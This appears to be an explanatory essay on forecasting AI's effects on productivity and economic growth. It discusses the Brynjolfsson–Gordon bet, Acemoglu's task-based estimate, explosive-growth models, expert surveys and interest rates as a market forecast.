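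Other economists draw firmer conclusions from the figures, but they disagree with each other. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, prefers a measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that adjusts for people and machines being worked harder in good times. By that measure, productivity rose only 0.2% over the year to late 2025. Imas's *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* took the opposite view in March 2026, after a large upward revision to the official data. But The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* points out that output can also rise because companies are building data centres, whether or not the people who use them become more productive.

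A new technology can lower measured productivity at first, so slow growth does not prove that AI is having no effect. Suppose 100 workers produce 100 units a year, and ten of them spend a year reorganising the company around AI. Output falls to 90 units, so measured productivity drops by 10%, although the ten workers have built something valuable that the statistics leave out. If the reorganised company later produces 115 units, measured productivity jumps. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve. Syverson and two colleagues found that earlier technologies could depress measured productivity for well over a decade.

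*Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2019) had already described the contrast between impressive technology and poor productivity figures. The J-curve is a plausible explanation, but unless its supporters say when the upturn should come, it can fit almost any data, because they can read weak growth as an early point on the curve and strong growth as a later one.

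The evidence on jobs is also mixed. One American study, discussed in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to other workers. A Danish study found a similar decline but no strong link to whether employers had adopted AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert on the LEAP panel nevertheless predicted in late 2025 that people with no more than a year's experience would make up about 7% of new hires at large technology companies through 2040, half the 2023 share.

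### A ten-year bet on productivity

Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, bet Robert Gordon of Northwestern University that productivity in American private business, excluding farms, would grow by more than 1.8% a year on average from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. The stake was only $400, and Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025) describes the wager as more of a bet on their reputations.

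Brynjolfsson argued that AI would affect almost every industry and speed up discovery, after a delay while companies reorganised. Gordon pointed out that productivity had grown by only 1.1% a year in the 2010s, so growth would have to rise by more than 60%. *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, a post by a friend and business partner of Brynjolfsson, gives both arguments. In early 2026 Brynjolfsson wrote that the economy was entering a "harvest phase", but did not yet claim victory.

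Brynjolfsson is well ahead. If productivity has grown 2.2% a year since late 2019, Gordon can win only if it grows by less than about 1% a year from now until the end of 2029. Even if growth returned to the 1.1% of the 2010s, Brynjolfsson's average for the decade would be 1.84%, just enough for him to win.

Revisions to the data could still make the contest closer. In early 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) raised its estimate of growth since 2019 from 2.0% a year to 2.2%, mainly because people had worked fewer hours than it had estimated. Under the earlier 2.0% estimate, Gordon would win if growth stayed below about 1.4% for the rest of the period. The estimate for 2024 has risen from 2.7% to 3.2%, according to Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026).

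A win for Brynjolfsson would be weak evidence that AI caused the improvement. Gordon and Sayed (2024) later calculated that productivity would have grown by 1.9% a year in the 2010s without the effects of the 2008–09 recession and the rehiring that followed. If that is right, the underlying rate was already above the threshold at the start of the 2020s, and Brynjolfsson could win even if AI had no effect. Gordon's mistake would then have been to extrapolate from a decade in which temporary factors made growth unusually low.

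### How well anyone forecasts growth

Changes in productivity growth have repeatedly surprised official forecasters. In its reviews, the Congressional Budget Office, which makes economic forecasts for Congress, lists such changes among the main causes of its large errors. After productivity growth slowed in the early 1970s, forecasters kept expecting it to return to its old rate and predicted too much economic growth. They predicted too little after productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s. According to a Cato Institute opinion article defending tax cuts, the office's two-year growth forecasts were about one percentage point too low on average from 1983 to 2000.

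The revival led some forecasters to expect too much. Gordon's *Exploding Productivity Growth* (2003) reports that the most optimistic business economists expected the American economy's capacity to grow 4% a year, while the trustees of the Social Security pension system assumed 1.8% far into the future. Over 75 years, growth of 4% would make the economy about 20 times as large, and growth of 1.8% less than four times. Gordon later estimated that capacity grew 2.4% a year in 2000–07, much closer to the trustees' figure.

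Gordon is known as a pessimist, but his long-run forecast has so far been too high. In *Revisiting U.S. Productivity Growth over the Past Century* (2010), he predicted that business productivity would grow by 2.05% a year from 2007 to 2027. The official rates for 2007–19 and the years since combine to about 1.75% a year.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made a much larger error by assuming that the economy would accelerate along with computing. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited*, his theory implied that the American economy would grow at least 3.5% a year from about 2002, but actual growth was much slower. Correctly predicting that computers will keep improving quickly is therefore not enough to predict economic growth.

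Economists are very uncertain about growth over a century. Peter Christensen, Kenneth Gillingham and William Nordhaus surveyed experts in a 2018 study and compared the answers with a statistical model's estimates. They put median growth in world output per person at 2.1% a year from 2010 to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. At the median rate, people in 2100 would be 6.5 times as rich as in 2010. They would be 2.4 times as rich if growth were one standard deviation lower, and 17 times as rich if it were one standard deviation higher.

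Ulrich Müller, James Stock and Mark Watson used data for 113 countries from 1900 to 2017 to project each country's income over the next hundred years. Pooling the countries narrowed the prediction intervals, but they were still very wide. The central forecasts in this field nonetheless look similar. Liu and McKibbin (2025), in *Long-Term Projections of the World Economy*, report that most studies expect growth in world output per person to keep slowing in the coming decades. Agreement about the middle of such wide ranges is weak evidence that the forecasts will be accurate.

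### Acemoglu's multiplication

The economist Daron Acemoglu tried to work out AI's effect from the tasks it could perform instead of extending past growth. His 2024 forecast is for total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined:

gain = share of tasks exposed × share of those worth automating × cost saving × labour's share of costs

The table compares his inputs with those Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used in the same formula that year, as listed in MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*.

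| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI, as a share of GDP | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those worth automating | 23% | 50% |
| Cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

Each input differs by at most a factor of three, but the differences multiply, so the results differ by a factor of ten. The gain Acemoglu estimates would add less than 0.07 percentage points to annual growth, too little to notice in the statistics.

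Newer evidence suggests that some of his inputs are too low. The 27% saving came from early studies of call centre workers and people doing writing tasks. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) is based on experiments with consultants, data analysts and managers. It projects a productivity gain of 175% and calculates that AI could add about 20% to productivity over ten years.

That calculation uses a productivity gain where Acemoglu uses a cost saving. A worker who becomes 175% more productive produces 2.75 times as much per hour, which cuts the labour cost of each unit by 64%. The calculation also leaves out the fact that only some tasks are worth automating. With a 64% saving and Acemoglu's other inputs, the gain is about 1.6% over ten years, more than double his figure but far below 20%.

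Acemoglu's estimate of adoption also looks low. Multiplying his 20% by 23% implies that companies will use AI profitably for 4.6% of tasks after ten years, but Todd reports that AI was already assisting with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025. The two figures are not directly comparable, since assistance may save little money. Still, if companies eventually use AI profitably for four times as many tasks as Acemoglu assumed, the gain is four times as large.

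Acemoglu acknowledged huge uncertainty in his response to *AI and Growth*, a Kent Clark Center survey of prominent economists. He said that the applications needed for substantial growth did not exist yet and would take time to perfect and adopt. If he is right that adoption will take time, his forecast could be fairly accurate for its first few years even if it is too low in the long run.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic's research institute, uses a fuller version of this approach that also models new investment and displaced workers' search for jobs. The unemployment figures in the table come from Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

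| Scenario for 2030 | Share of tasks done with AI | GDP compared with no AI | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | 1.6% higher | Little changed |
| Substantial | 12% | 8.3% higher | 4.6% |
| Extreme | Nearly a third | 32% higher | Nearly 12% |

Korinek and colleagues give no probabilities for their three scenarios. They also asked 10,980 American adults what they expected AI to do, and the median answers produced results close to the "substantial" scenario. Almost all the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027, so today's low unemployment is compatible with any of them. World3's scenarios were also hard to tell apart using early data, because they stayed close together until about 2020.

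### When growth could explode

Acemoglu's formula describes a one-time gain spread over ten years. Other models allow AI to change the rate of growth itself. In these models machines replace people in both production and research, so more output pays for more machines, the machines make more discoveries, and the discoveries raise output again. Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones studied such a model in 2019. In a simple version with a fixed number of workers, growth keeps accelerating if

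β > (1 − α)(1 − φ)

Here α is the percentage by which output rises when the economy has 1% more machines, and β is the same figure for research. The term 1 − φ measures how quickly discoveries become harder to make. If it is 3, a 1% improvement needs eight times as much research once the level of technology has doubled.

Suppose α and β are both 0.4. The right-hand side is then 0.6 × 3, or 1.8, so growth does not explode. If AI raises both to 0.8, the right-hand side falls to 0.6, and growth explodes. In this example, that happens once both exceed 0.75. Partial automation may therefore have little effect on the growth rate for years, until a little more automation has a very large effect. If this model is right, a forecaster can't rule out explosive growth just because growth has been steady so far.

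The main objection is that α and β may not stay high. If machines do some tasks almost for free, people spend most of their money on the remaining tasks, and those tasks limit growth. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes how Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti build this into a growth model by assuming that tasks are poor substitutes for one another.

Korinek and colleagues assume the same, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. Suppose that, in a simple economy with that elasticity, AI does half of all tasks for free and in unlimited amounts. Output doubles if the workers AI replaces do no other work, and quadruples if they all move to the remaining tasks. Quadrupling over 20 years means growth of 7.2% a year, but that growth then stops unless AI takes over more tasks.

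The objection is weaker if robots can soon do physical work as well. Korinek and colleagues assume no rapid progress in robotics, and their model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation. They therefore consider their estimate of AI's effect through research a lower bound. Even so, annual growth reaches 15% by 2030 in their extreme scenario.

People who argue that explosive growth is plausible often mean something even faster. Two well-known reports on the subject, by Tom Davidson and by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, set the threshold at 30% a year for the world economy, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth*. At that rate, the world economy would double in less than three years. Erdil and Besiroglu gave about even odds of growth that fast by 2100 if developers build AI that can replace most human labour.

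Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that AI's capabilities are increasing very rapidly but think that even 10% growth is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. Growth that fast would require rapid automation in every industry, continued spending on what AI produces, enough buyers and investment, no ruinous cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up research. They consider 4 to 5% a more reasonable baseline, which would make people about twice as rich in 15 years, compared with ten times as rich at 16.6%. They suggest that forecasters first decide what level of income they expect, then calculate the growth rate from it.

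Benjamin Moll bet on this view in August 2026. He and Andrew Ho risk $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill and two others. Moll and Ho win unless American GDP per person rises by 15% within a year by the end of 2033. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), which sets out the terms, requires output to be 15% above its previous peak, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count.

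At those odds, the side betting on fast growth breaks even on average if its chance of winning is 20%. But they would collect their winnings in a much richer country, where an extra dollar probably matters less to them, so the bet is probably worth taking only if they think the chance is well above 20%. They could also lose even if growth reached 8%, which would be extraordinary by past standards.

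### What economists and forecasters expect

Most economists expect AI to have a moderate effect on economic growth. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues, several of them from the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and the public. The median economist expected American GDP to grow by 2.5% a year from 2025 to 2029, compared with about 2% in most official and private forecasts.

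They also asked for forecasts that assumed rapid AI progress, meaning AI that surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030.

| Group | Chance of rapid progress | Growth in 2045–49, all things considered | Growth in 2045–49 if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Superforecasters | 13% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| AI specialists | – | 3.0% | 5.3% |

Experts have repeatedly underestimated AI's capabilities, so these groups may have put the chance of rapid progress too low. But by their own answers, even economists who were certain of rapid progress would raise their growth forecast for 2025–29 only from 2.5% to 3.3%. The researchers found that experts disagree more about what capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it will arrive.

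The economists' usual reason for expecting modest growth was that new technologies spread slowly. Electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to affect productivity. They also cited ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of chips and energy. However, there was a lot of uncertainty around the median forecasts. The economists' pooled ranges for 2045–49 under rapid progress implied a 10% chance that growth would exceed 8.4% a year.

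The economists may not represent their profession well. The researchers invited 4,866 experts of all kinds and used answers from 121, including 69 economists. They adjusted for experience and region but could not adjust for interest in AI.

### Interest rates as a market forecast

Bond prices reflect the views of far more people, with far more money at stake. If people expect to be much richer in future, they have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. Both push up the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation. A standard economic model gives

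real interest rate = impatience + γ × expected growth

where γ measures how much less an extra dollar matters to people as they become richer. If impatience is 1% and γ is 1, growth of 2% implies a real rate of 3%, and growth of 15% implies 16%. Fear that AI will kill everyone should also raise rates, because people who don't expect to survive have no reason to save. Long-term real rates should therefore rise if investors expect AI to transform the world, whether they think the result will be good or bad.

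An investor who expected explosive growth to raise real interest rates from 3% to 6% could profit by selling 30-year bonds now and buying them back after the rise. A promise of $100 in 30 years is worth about $41 today at a real rate of 3% and about $17 at 6%, so the investor could buy the bonds back for less than half the price. In 2025 the real yield on 30-year American government bonds was about 2.5%, which suggests that investors did not expect explosive growth.

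One reply is that bond investors may share the beliefs of the forecasters who underestimated AI. The few who disagree can't easily correct bond prices, because they might have to wait ten years to be proved right and could run out of money first. Investors who expect AI to make the country richer but fear losing their own jobs may also save more, which would lower interest rates.

The evidence that real rates predict growth is also limited. Governments have sold inflation-protected bonds for only a few decades, and growth never changed by close to the amount at issue in that time. Government borrowing or a change in central bank policy could also raise rates. Low rates therefore suggest that a boom is not widely expected, but they are not strong evidence that one won't happen.

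### The Industrial Revolution as a precedent

The growth rate has changed permanently at least once. Suppose the average income in a country was $5,000 in today's money in 1870, and that it had grown by 1.9% a year for the previous two centuries. In 1670 people would have lived on about $116 a year, which is too little to survive. So although the early records are poor, growth before the 19th century must have been much slower than it has been since.

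A forecaster in 1750 who extended the growth trend of the past few centuries would have missed the Industrial Revolution. People who expect explosive growth from AI take that period as proof that a new technology can multiply the growth rate. They argue that earlier machines still needed people to run them, and that AI could remove this limit.

Sceptics point to the steady growth of American output per person. It has risen by about 1.9% a year for more than 150 years, through the arrival of electricity, cars and computers, according to a Federal Reserve chart described by Moneywise. Syverson calculates that earlier technologies of this kind raised productivity growth by 1 to 1.5 percentage points for a decade or two. On this record, AI could cause a boom as large as any before it and still leave growth far below 10%.

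Gordon suggests that fast growth may have been the exception. *The Coming Productivity Growth* (2021) summarises his view that there was little growth before 1800 and may be little again. In *The Demise of U.S. Economic Growth* (2014), he notes that American productivity grew 0.8 percentage points a year faster in the eight decades before 1972 than in the four decades after.

The Industrial Revolution is a single case, so it cannot show how often such changes happen. It also does not support a forecast of explosive growth within a few years, because British income per person grew by less than 1% a year for decades after the first steam-powered factories opened. If AI followed the same path, MacAskill could be right that it will transform the economy and still lose his bet in 2033.
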